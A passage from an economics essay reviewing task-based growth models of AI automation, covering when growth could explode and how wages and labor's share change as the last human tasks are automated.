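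This route to an explosion disappears when σ is below 1 and the automated shares stay fixed. Suppose machines do half of the tasks in research and one unit of human labor does the rest. At σ = 1, adding 1 percent more machines always raises research effort by half a percent, so the loop never weakens. At σ = 0.5, the gain is also half a percent with one machine, but only about 0.01 percent with 100. The same happens in goods production. The loop may amplify improvements for a while, but it weakens toward zero as machines accumulate, and growth is again limited by the people who do the remaining tasks.

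In this model, with complementary tasks and fixed automated shares, growth therefore explodes only if machines do all the tasks in production or all the tasks in research. This requirement is much stronger than the one at σ = 1. Someone who thinks 80 percent automation is enough for an explosion has to defend σ = 1 or higher, as well as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The next section covers the case in which the human share keeps shrinking toward zero.

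### Could new ideas run out?

Full automation removes people as a bottleneck, but other bottlenecks may remain. For example, discoveries may keep getting harder to make. Aghion and colleagues give two possible reasons. Researchers may need to learn more and more before they can contribute, which may be less of a problem for AI because it can absorb far more knowledge than a person. Or the easy discoveries may already have been made, in which case a better researcher faces the same shortage.

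If discoveries get harder to make, that can prevent an explosion when machines do only research, but not in the standard model when machines do everything. In the condition above, full automation of production makes 1−a zero, so the inequality holds for any φ as long as machines do some of the research. The stock of machines grows 15 percent a year even without new technology. If a third of that growth carries over into technology, technology improves by about 5 percent a year, which makes the stock of machines grow even faster.

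Progress could still have a maximum speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding researchers doesn't make a crop ripen or a clinical trial finish sooner. Trammell and Korinek consider models in which such delays limit the growth rate of technology, however much research the economy does. A fully automated economy would then have a Type I rather than a Type II explosion. If useful discoveries ran out altogether, A would stop rising and growth would stay at sA − δ.

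Firms might also lose their reason to invent. An inventor profits from a new process only until someone finds a better one, and if improvements arrive ever faster, that period shrinks toward zero. Both reviews of this argument treat it as a limit on what private firms would choose to do. A government that paid for research directly could avoid this limit, so it seems less fundamental than a shortage of discoveries.

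### Tasks that stay slow even when machines do them

Even if machines do every task, they may improve at very different rates. Aghion and colleagues find that computing speed rose by a factor of about 100 billion between a 1943 codebreaking computer and the fastest supercomputer of 2016. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient over the same period, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into useful work. If energy and computing are complements, better computing can't make up for slow gains in energy efficiency.

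They apply the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Even if its ability at cognitive tasks became infinite, the direct effect on output could be modest as long as physical tasks were essential. The effect would be much larger if the AI could also find ways to improve physical work without limit. They model both cases, and which one is right depends on how far physical processes are from their natural limits.

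A slow task restricts output less if machines can do it than if only people can, because the economy can build more machines. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at half of all tasks but don't improve at the other half. All the machines can then move to the slow half. With σ = 0.5, output per machine rises fourfold, and growth in the example economy goes from 15 to 75 percent a year. With σ = 0.3, growth rises to about 49 percent. The slow tasks limit the growth rate, but output can keep growing without bound.

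These growth rates assume that factories can build new machines as fast as the saving formula requires. If a robot or a power plant takes years to build no matter how many other machines help, the true limit on growth is lower. Aghion and colleagues point out that economic growth has not accelerated despite enormous gains in computing. This supports the idea that slow tasks matter, but people still did many of those tasks, so we can infer little from it about how slow they would be in a fully automated economy.

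### Fixed resources

A resource that nobody can make more of could eventually stop growth. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals or matter to their model, the economy stops accumulating machines at some finite level, even with full automation. How soon this happens depends on how important the resource is.

Suppose output is A·K^(1−r)·M^r, where M is the fixed resource and r is its share of income. Suppose also that output per machine is 1 at first, with 20 percent saving, 5 percent wear and no technological progress. Growth then slows as follows:

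| Resource share (r) | Growth at first | Growth after machines increase 1,000-fold | Increase in machines before growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 9.2% | 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 10% | 15% | 5.0% | 1 million-fold |
| 20% | 15% | 0.02% | 1,000-fold |

Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of today's economy below 5 percent and see no clear rise in it. In this version, growth continues with steady technological progress. If technology improves 1 percent a year, long-run growth is about 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third, but 20 percent when machines have replaced all labor and only a 5 percent share goes to natural resources.

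The formula above keeps the resource's share at 5 percent because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the resource and everything else. If the two are instead complements, the share rises toward 100 percent as machines accumulate, and output approaches a ceiling, just as it does when people do the last tasks. Growth then depends on finding ways to get more from each unit of the resource. If those discoveries get harder quickly enough, growth slows even though machines do all the production and research.

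Energy gives some idea of how long this could take. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. If energy use grew along with output at 15 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 61 years, or about 32 years at 30 percent. Output would by then have grown about 5,000-fold. Greater efficiency, nuclear power or energy from space would extend this period, while the need to leave some sunlight for plants would shorten it.

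## What if the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it?

If tasks are complementary and the automated shares stay fixed, growth can't explode without full automation. But those shares may keep rising. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. If this loop is strong enough, the human share of tasks can fall so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date, even though people still do some of the work until then.

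Jones and Tonetti model this loop and simulate it far into the future. Unless another version is named, the results below come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated March 29, 2026, in which they warn that the numbers may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a later version as a working paper on November 23, 2026, so some of these numbers may already be out of date.

### How the model decides which tasks machines do

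The model lines up the tasks from the one at which machines are best relative to people (i = 0) to the one at which they are worst (i = 1). People are equally productive at all of them. New ideas raise the productivity of machines by the same percentage on every task, but machines start from very different levels. A fixed profile, f(i), describes those differences:

f(i) = (1−i)^μ / (1 + μ₀(1−i)^μ) + f̄

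Here μ measures how steeply machine productivity falls toward the hard end of the line, and μ₀ adjusts the shape of the curve. The constant f̄ is the value of f at the hardest task, where 1−i is zero.

As before, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. If f̄ is zero and only hard tasks remain, halving the human share requires the cost advantage of machines over people to grow by a factor of 2^μ. With μ = 3.93, that is a 15-fold gain. (Jones and Tonetti print μ as 3.46 and μ₀ as 3.93. Their other results only follow if μ is 3.93, so they seem to have swapped the two.)

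In the slower simulation, machine productivity initially grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, and wages rise roughly 2 percent a year relative to the cost of machines. At that combined pace, a 15-fold gain takes about 49 years. Faster growth shortens this time because it raises wages, which gives firms more reason to automate.

### How the hardest task decides among three futures

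New ideas multiply machine productivity on each task. If that productivity starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero however many ideas the economy accumulates. If it starts at one billionth of human productivity, enough new ideas will eventually make machines the cheaper choice. The value of f̄ therefore decides what happens in the long run:

| Machine productivity on the hardest tasks | Human share of tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth per person |
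|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for a whole group of tasks (f̄ below 0) | Never falls below a fixed level | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5%, the rate at which people improve |
| Zero only at the very last task (f̄ = 0) | Approaches zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Settles or explodes, depending on the feedback loop |
| Above zero on every task (f̄ above 0) | Reaches zero at a finite date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

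When f̄ is below zero, the economy ends up limited by the output ceiling derived earlier, which rises only as fast as people get better at their work. When f̄ is above zero, it ends up with AK growth in which the machines also keep improving. Jones and Tonetti use f̄ = 0 as their baseline.

Nobody can observe f̄ today, because machines are useless at some tasks and the data would look the same whether their productivity at those tasks was zero or tiny. Jones and Tonetti fit the rest of the profile to estimates of the automated share and of capital's income share between 1950 and 2023. They acknowledge that this history doesn't determine the long run, so they simulate all three futures. In the first, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

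### The feedback loop

The general level of technology depends on the stock of ideas, Q, which grows through research:

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ

R is output spent on research, q is research productivity, λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra spending speeds up research, and φ measures how past ideas affect new ones, as in the previous section. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2.

Research in this model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, and machines take over each task in research and production at the same time. Research spending is a fixed share of output, and investment in machines is fixed at 20 percent of output. In reality, investors would probably respond to rising returns, as they do in GATE, so fixing the investment share may make growth too slow.

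If output rises by 1 percent, research spending also rises by 1 percent, and the stock of ideas eventually rises by a third of a percent. In the slower simulation, each additional percent of ideas eventually raises output per person by 2.86 percent, once firms have automated more tasks and built more machines. After one turn of the loop, the initial 1 percent rise has therefore led to a further rise of 2.86/3, or about 0.95 percent.

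Jones and Tonetti call this number Φ. (It has nothing to do with the Φ that Korinek and Suh use for the automated share.) The general formula is:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) · [e_h + e_m · c/(1−c)]

e_h is the percentage by which people become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, e_m is the same percentage for machines, and c is capital's long-run share of income. Because c equals 1/(μ(1−σ)), Φ depends on σ. In the slower simulation, e_h is 0.5, e_m is 4.13 and c is 0.364, so the bracketed expression is 0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57, or 2.86.

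If Φ is below 1, each turn of the loop adds less than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate. With n as the rate of population growth, that rate is:

Long-run growth per person = Φ·n/(1−Φ)

| Φ | Population grows 1% a year | Population grows 0.5% a year | Constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 9.5% | 0% |
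| 0.99 | 99% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Above 1 | Explodes | Explodes | Explodes |

Population matters because more people produce more output, which funds more research. If Φ is below 1 and the population stops growing, growth per person fades to zero, even though machines keep taking over tasks. The 19 percent in the fourth row therefore depends on the population growing by 1 percent a year forever, which is a strong assumption.

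If Φ is above 1, each turn of the loop adds more than the last, and growth becomes explosive even without population growth. Both formulas describe the baseline future, where the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it.

### Can growth explode before automation is complete?

In the baseline future with Φ above 1, people do a positive share of tasks at every date before output becomes infinite. Output can therefore grow without bound before machines do the last task. This qualifies the previous section's conclusion, which assumed a fixed automated share.

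The ceiling formula still holds at each moment. With σ = 0.3, the output ceiling rises 27-fold each time the human share falls by a factor of ten. In the explosive case, machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the human share reaches zero at a finite date and the ceiling becomes infinite on that same date.

No real economy would reach that date, but the formula also applies before then. If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, output per person could rise a millionfold while people still did about one task in 80,000. If the economy stayed on the baseline path, they would receive about 64 percent of all income.

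An economy can therefore reach any feasible level of output without complete automation, as long as the human share of tasks keeps falling toward zero. If the share stops at 3 percent, or even at 0.001 percent, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, regardless of Φ.

When Φ is below 1, output can also grow very fast while people still do some of the tasks. At the long-run growth rate of 19 percent, machines take over about 11 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so the human share halves roughly every six years.

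*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result that weak links slow growth with another model in which bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own model allows both outcomes, and in the baseline future Φ determines which one occurs.

### If AI continues historical patterns

Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, with σ = 0.3 both times. In the slower run, machines everywhere keep improving as they have in the US private business sector since 1950. Φ is 0.95, and output per person initially grows 2 percent a year.

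Growth then speeds up, but only to about 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, output per person is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the baseline future, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but Jones and Tonetti note that this takes a very long time because Φ is so close to 1.

The three futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. They differ only in how well machines do the hardest few percent of tasks, and at historical rates the economy takes a long time to reach those tasks. In this simulation, machines initially take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, the human share of tasks would take about 109 years to fall from 19 percent to 3 percent.

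The ceiling is also far away. If people kept 3 percent of tasks forever, unlimited machines could raise output per person about 18-fold from its 2023 level, even if people never got better at those tasks. An economy growing 2 to 2.5 percent a year would need more than a century to reach that level. Under these assumptions, people alive today would be almost unaffected by whether the last few percent of tasks can ever be automated.

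Part of the acceleration comes from the model's residual, which captures everything other than better machines and better people. To match the historical data, Jones and Tonetti assume the residual initially falls by 0.6 percent a year, then let that rate drift slowly toward zero. Growth would rise as this drag faded even if automation never sped up, so the increase from 2 to 2.5 percent overstates what the feedback loop contributes by 2075.

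The long-run figure of 19 percent is fragile too. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is approximately

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining tasks automated each year at the start, 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve, and 3 percent is the initial growth of total output. With x = 1.7 percent, Φ reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32 instead of 0.3. If x were half as large, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 percent. Since x rests on a language model's judgments, an error of that size is possible.

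### If every machine improves like a computer

In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as they have in the US computer industry since 1987. Their productivity grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's, and Φ is 2.06. Growth per person starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. By then, output per person is about 2.4 times what steady 2 percent growth would have produced. It becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people keep some essential tasks forever.

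The three futures therefore separate within about 40 years instead of 75 or more. At the initial automation rate of 4 percent a year, the human share would take 46 years to fall from 19 to 3 percent, but the rate keeps rising, so the fall takes less time. Whether machines can eventually do every task could matter a great deal to people now in their twenties.

Jones and Tonetti emphasize that even this explosion is slow. The time until output becomes infinite is roughly 1/((Φ−1)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. This formula gives about 23 years here, but the full simulation takes about 40. They attribute the delay to weak links.

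The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent. Actual US growth has stayed far below that, so the computer case has not held up as a forecast so far. If machines everywhere did not begin to improve as quickly as that case assumes until 2026, the explosion would presumably come about six years later than in the simulation. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture of both.

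### How the numbers changed in early 2026

Jones and Tonetti presented an earlier version of these results in February 2026. That version, dated January 15, had only one set of numbers:

| | January version | March version, private business | March version, computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yearly productivity gain of machines over people | 5.0 points | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
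| Initial growth per person | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Output per person in 2060, relative to initial trend | 19% higher | 13% higher | Infinite, unless some tasks stay human |
| Baseline future | Explodes | Settles at 19% growth | Explodes before 2060 |

With the January numbers, continuing the historical pattern led to an explosion, and the rough formula puts infinite output 178 years away. By March, the same pattern led to steady growth, mainly because Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ and their estimate of how fast machines improve.

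In its summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy reports that AI may bring explosive growth after a 75-year delay, which could give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk. The computer case, added in March, has no such delay. Jones raised the numbers slightly again in a May talk. In the faster case, labeled "Moore's Law Everywhere" in the slides, growth reached 13 percent by 2040 instead of nearly 10 percent.

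These changes barely affect the path for the next few decades if historical patterns hold, but they change the long-run outcome a lot. It seems unwise to rely on any particular value for that outcome.

### Is the assumed speed of automation too slow?

Dominic Coey's essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. The essay appeared on March 11, before Jones and Tonetti released the version with the computer case.

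Several of Coey's objections concern how research responds to bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage on every task. In practice, scarce tasks become expensive, so firms have strong incentives to direct research at them. More targeted research would flatten the profile f(i) for the hardest tasks, which amounts to lowering μ.

However, firms also had these incentives between 1950 and 2023, and Jones and Tonetti fitted the profile to that period, so their numbers already include the usual amount of targeting. Coey's objection holds only if AI makes research better at removing bottlenecks than it has been. That is plausible, since researchers have only recently had machines that can work on almost any problem.

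Coey also doubts that λ and φ will stay the same as AI changes research. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or search among hypotheses more efficiently, which would raise λ. The next table shows how Φ changes when we vary one number at a time in the private business case.

| Change | New Φ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Elasticity across tasks (σ) from 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.18 |
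| Steepness of the task profile (μ) from 3.93 to 3.46 | 1.13 |
| Effect of past ideas on research (φ) from −2 to −1.5 | 1.14 |
| Machines improve 5.1% a year at first instead of 4.1% | 1.14 |
| People improve 1% a year at first instead of 0.5% | 1.12 |

Each of these modest changes is enough to turn steady long-run growth into an explosion. But a Φ slightly above 1 has little effect for a long time. If growth starts at 2 percent, then by the rough formula output becomes infinite in about 350 years with Φ = 1.14 and in about 47 years with Φ = 2.06.

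Over the next few decades, the initial productivity of research matters more. Research productivity, q, doesn't appear in the formula for Φ, but when Jones and Tonetti gave it a one-time increase of 25 percent in the January version, output per person after 20 years was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent. So if AI makes researchers even modestly more productive than historical trends imply, the model's growth over the next two decades rises substantially. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt the slower simulation.

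The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. The computer case partly makes up for this by having all machines improve quickly, but 9.5 percentage points a year is still very slow compared with the 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI that Epoch AI reported in 2026. This gap matters less than its size suggests, because cheaper AI at tasks machines already do adds little when tasks are complements. The same progress would matter much more if it quickly let AI take over the tasks that people still do.

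Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines. Jones and Tonetti could reply that their model already covers this, because they show that a new way of doing a task has the same effect as an improvement in an existing way. A digital worker would then count as a better machine. Adding digital workers separately would matter if an economy could build up its stock of them much faster than its other machines, or if digital workers could do tasks near the hard end of the line.

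Coey also points out that people often work with AI on a single task, whereas in the model either people or machines do each task. If AI made people better at the bottleneck tasks, those tasks would hold output back less. This matters most if people keep some tasks forever, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti chose a rate of 0.5 percent a year by introspection. If AI raised it to 2 percent, long-run growth would also be 2 percent.

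One possible reply is to divide the work into smaller tasks. If AI reads a scan and a doctor decides on the treatment, we can count the reading as automated and the decision as human, and the doctor is no better at deciding than before. This works when the two tasks are separable, but it's less convincing when AI improves the doctor's decision.

The most basic objection is that general-purpose AI breaks the historical pattern. Between 1950 and 2023, engineers built most machines for a narrow purpose, so machines took over tasks gradually. A system that can learn almost any task could take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. Data ending in 2023 would hardly show this, and someone who expects capable general-purpose robots by around 2030 has little reason to extrapolate from those data.

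The model is consistent with this view only if automation is much faster. Suppose the human share of tasks falls from 19 to 1.9 percent in ten years. Machines would have to take over about 23 percent of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 1.7 percent in the private business case and 4 percent at the start of the computer case. At 1.7 percent a year, the same fall would take 135 years. At 23 percent, labor would become about 33 percent more effective each year, so output could grow very fast if the economy could build enough machines.

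This disagreement is much more about how fast automation spreads than about whether weak links matter. To support a slower pace, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The example shows that the last part of a task can take much longer to automate than early successes suggest, but it is only one technology, and for most of that period its software was far less general than AI is now.

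Jones has also helped write a much faster scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

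Tasks are complements in all three scenarios, with σ = 0.5. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI spreads and how much it improves each task. Even in the extreme scenario, the feedback from research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some links between research and automation. Almost all the rapid growth therefore comes from a burst of automation, which could happen whether Φ was above or below 1. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so we can't use it to determine how long such growth would last.

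Rapid progress in AI doesn't have to lead to a burst of this size. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Growth in 2040 is a little over 2 percent in Jones and Tonetti's private business case and nearly 10 percent in their computer case.

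## What happens to wages as the last tasks are automated?

In the task model, the shortage of human work that limits output also makes that work valuable. If the automated share stays fixed and machines become abundant, the wage approaches the output ceiling per worker, and labor's share of income approaches 100 percent. Once machines can do every task, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work earns. Wages can therefore rise for a long time as automation spreads, then fall steeply as the last tasks are automated.

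### How scarcity sets the wage

While labor is scarce, Korinek and Suh's equations imply a simple rule for relative pay:

Wage / earnings of one machine = (k/l)^(1/σ)

Here k is machine input per automated task, K/β, and l is labor per human task, L/(1−β). If l is half of k, the wage is four times the rental rate of a machine at σ = 0.5 and 32 times at σ = 0.2.

The next table applies this to an economy with 99 percent automation, σ = 0.5 and A = 1.

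| Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labor's share of income | Wage if machines could do every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 926 | 86 | 9% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 2,550 | 51% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,903 | 9,807 | 99% | 1 |

With a million machines per worker, automating the last 1 percent of tasks raises output 101-fold and cuts the wage from 9,807 to 1. In this model, people would also earn 1 if there were no machines.

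### Why wages fall before the last task

Korinek and Suh give an example with ten machines per worker and σ = 0.2. Their formula produces these results as automation spreads and the number of machines stays the same:

| Automated share | Output | Wage | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | close to 0 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
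| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| 91% (10/11) | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The wage rises until machines do slightly more than 80 percent of tasks. It then falls by about 85 percent before automation reaches the threshold K/(K+L), here 10/11, beyond which labor is no longer scarce. Output keeps rising while the wage falls, but machine owners receive more than the whole increase. When the wage stops falling, the remaining 9 percent of tasks still need people.

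Two opposing effects produce this hump. The productivity effect raises wages, because giving a task to abundant machines increases output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The displacement effect lowers wages, because people who leave the automated task move into the remaining tasks. At 50 percent automation, each additional percentage point of automation raises wages by about 12.5 percent through productivity and lowers them by about 10 percent through displacement. At 88 percent, the productivity effect is about the same size, but displacement lowers wages by about 42 percent, because one more point of automation adds 9 percent to the labor on each remaining task, compared with 2 percent at 50 percent automation.

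The formula also implies that, with a fixed number of machines, more automation raises wages only until capital's share of income reaches σ times the automated share. In Korinek and Suh's calibration of today's economy, capital's share is 34 percent and σ times the automated share is 30 percent, so wages are already just past the peak. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for 2023 give 42 and 24 percent, which put wages well past the peak.

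*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the present. It proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that further automation would still raise average wages, though perhaps not in every sector. I don't put much weight on either answer. The wage in Korinek and Suh's calibration is within about 1 percent of its peak, so small changes in the data could move it to the other side of the peak. The calculation also assumes that nobody builds more or better machines as automation spreads.

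### Can new machines keep wages up?

More machines make human work scarcer again, so wages depend on whether the economy builds machines faster than it automates tasks. In the settled economy from the earlier examples, with 99 percent automation, σ = 0.5 and about 30,200 machines per worker, the wage is 5,700. If the automated share rises to 99.9 percent overnight, output almost quadruples, but the wage falls by 85 percent to about 860.

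If automation then stops at 99.9 percent and the economy keeps saving 20 percent of output, the wage returns to 5,700 within eight years and eventually reaches about 563,000. If automation instead goes to 100 percent, the wage falls to 1, and further saving doesn't raise it.

Korinek and Suh derive the long-run result when machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With their numbers, the stock of machines can grow 18 percent a year, which gives:

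| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Labor's long-run share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 15% | 6% | 0% |
| Above 18% | None, after a fall to A | 0% |

Their paper gives a labor share of one for automation rates between 9 and 18 percent a year, but wages grow more slowly than output at those rates, so the share must go to zero. Wages grow fastest when automation proceeds at 9 percent a year, even though labor's share goes to zero, so wages can rise rapidly while the labor share falls.

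In their simulations, if full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In both cases, the wage ends about 64 percent below where it started. In a fourth scenario, many tasks are automated quickly, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first, but by around year 9 the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again, and wages start to grow.

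A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted to maximize wage growth would start slowing it after year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually approach 100 percent of what the economy could have produced.

Building machines can lower wages before it raises them. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a group of tasks, the necessary computing hardware may not exist yet, so people keep doing them. Each new unit of hardware then replaces some workers and lowers wages. Wages start rising only after the hardware has replaced everyone on those tasks.

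A scarce natural resource makes the outlook for wages worse because it limits how many machines are worth building. When Korinek and Suh add one with a 10 percent share of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor loses its scarcity after 25, even though machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Better technology raises wages after full automation, because the wage then equals A. Wages would take about 52 years to recover from a 64 percent fall if A grew 2 percent a year, and about 11 years if it grew 10 percent.

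### Does full automation have to lower wages?

Growiec's model, in which a complex task has two complementary parts, has a similar reversal. If only people can do the second part, adding machines pushes labor's share toward 100 percent and wages toward an upper limit. If machines can do both parts, wages stop rising once machines start doing the second part, and labor's share falls toward zero.

This happens because people and machines are substitutes while both do the first part, and become complements once people do only the second. They become substitutes again if machines start doing the second part too.

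Wages stay constant after that only if human and machine work are perfect substitutes within each part. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 5, for example, wages grow at one fifth of the rate of output. In an economy growing 15 percent a year, wages would then grow 3 percent a year, even as labor's share of income went to zero.

Growiec also lets people choose their hours, and finds that they work more as partial automation deepens but eventually stop working under full automation. He calls this technological unemployment. But the household in his example consumes everything the machines produce, so it can stop working and live on machine income. People who own no machines would face a different choice. Growiec notes that unemployment could begin under partial automation if some people can't do the remaining tasks at any wage.

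In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is as low as it would be without machines, because working alongside machines no longer makes people more productive. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) argues that the wage need not be that low. Almost any economic model predicts that labor's share of output will fall a lot, but the wage is that share multiplied by output per worker, and output rises. Trammell also objects that the level at which wages stagnate in Korinek and Suh's model depends on an arbitrary choice about what else to hold constant.

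In one of Trammell's examples, robots are perfect substitutes for people, but both need equipment to work with. Suppose equipment receives a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labor is 1, and each worker now uses $200,000 of equipment. If a robot that can replace one worker costs $50,000, the wage falls by half. If it costs $400,000, the wage doesn't change. If it costs $3.2 million, nobody builds robots until equipment per worker has grown eightfold, and by then the wage has doubled. After that, the wage stays constant however many robots the economy adds.

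Wages can still fall toward zero if machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use, because investors then move capital away from those tools. Wages can also fall if robots and people compete for limited land or minerals. A wage collapse at full automation therefore depends on particular assumptions, while labor's share falls under a much wider range of assumptions. The price of robots relative to other equipment seems especially important, but the simplest task models leave it out.

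### The last 10 percent of a job

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job." On this argument, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill the working day, and people become about ten times as productive. He attributed the argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Amodei also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause major disruption.

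In the workshop where ten people move to the tenth task, whether all ten keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives an example with the same arithmetic, in which a calculator firm's ten workers become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm lays off nine workers.

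The next table assumes that the price falls by 90 percent and pay stays the same. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales compared with before | Workers needed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 0.2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

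In the CES formula, the elasticity of demand for any small group of tasks is about σ. So if tasks across the economy are complements, a job that becomes ten times as productive while others stay the same will usually lose workers to other jobs. Amodei's description can then be right about the economy as a whole but not about most of the individual jobs that AI transforms. An occupation could still grow if its product replaced the alternatives. For example, people who now do without a lawyer might buy legal advice if it were cheap.

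In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans responds to Amodei by asking what kind of work remains. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions and difficult clients. Fewer people are qualified for that job, so wages can rise while employment falls. If technology instead takes over the tasks that require the most expertise, more people can do the rest, and employment can rise while wages fall. Firms may also change which tasks a job includes. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could have one doctor both consult with physicians and oversee the software, or split that work between two specialists.

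The quality of the remaining work can improve too. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, output is the product of the quality of every task, and quality depends on how much time the worker gives it. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and machines match the worker's old quality on the ones they take over. Automating six tasks then multiplies output by 39, but automating nine multiplies it by only ten, because only one task gets the extra time. With nine tasks automated, output still rises even if the machines do each of them 20 percent worse than the worker did.

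The last task is also the one a firm has most reason to automate. Imas points out that if a $10 million system automates one of a job's 20 tasks, the firm still needs a worker for the other 19. If the same system automates the only remaining task, the firm saves the entire wage. Jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, may therefore be at greater risk than jobs with many, such as consulting, even if AI can currently do more of the consultant's tasks. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker is more valuable but the firm has a better alternative.

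Amodei used the 90 percent argument in January to describe the history of farming. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thinks AI probably won't follow the same course, partly because developers look for the gaps in what a model can do and train the next model to fill them. If a machine makes widgets but a person still has to load the material, and loading is 1 percent of the work, each worker can make 100 times as many widgets, but workers keep that gain only until the machine can also do the loading.

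So far, workers have experienced only partial automation. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a July 2026 analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who found no occupation in which the company's model Claude handled every task. He also found no relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, although hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had slowed. These findings are compatible with both of Amodei's arguments, which differ mainly on what happens after the last tasks are automated.

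### Why workers might want AI to be much better than they are

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of Aghion and colleagues' paper, argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that if AI replaces people at a task, workers should hope it is far better at the task than they are. A slightly better machine displaces workers without making the product much cheaper, but a vastly better one makes the product almost free, and people spend the money they save on things that still require human work.

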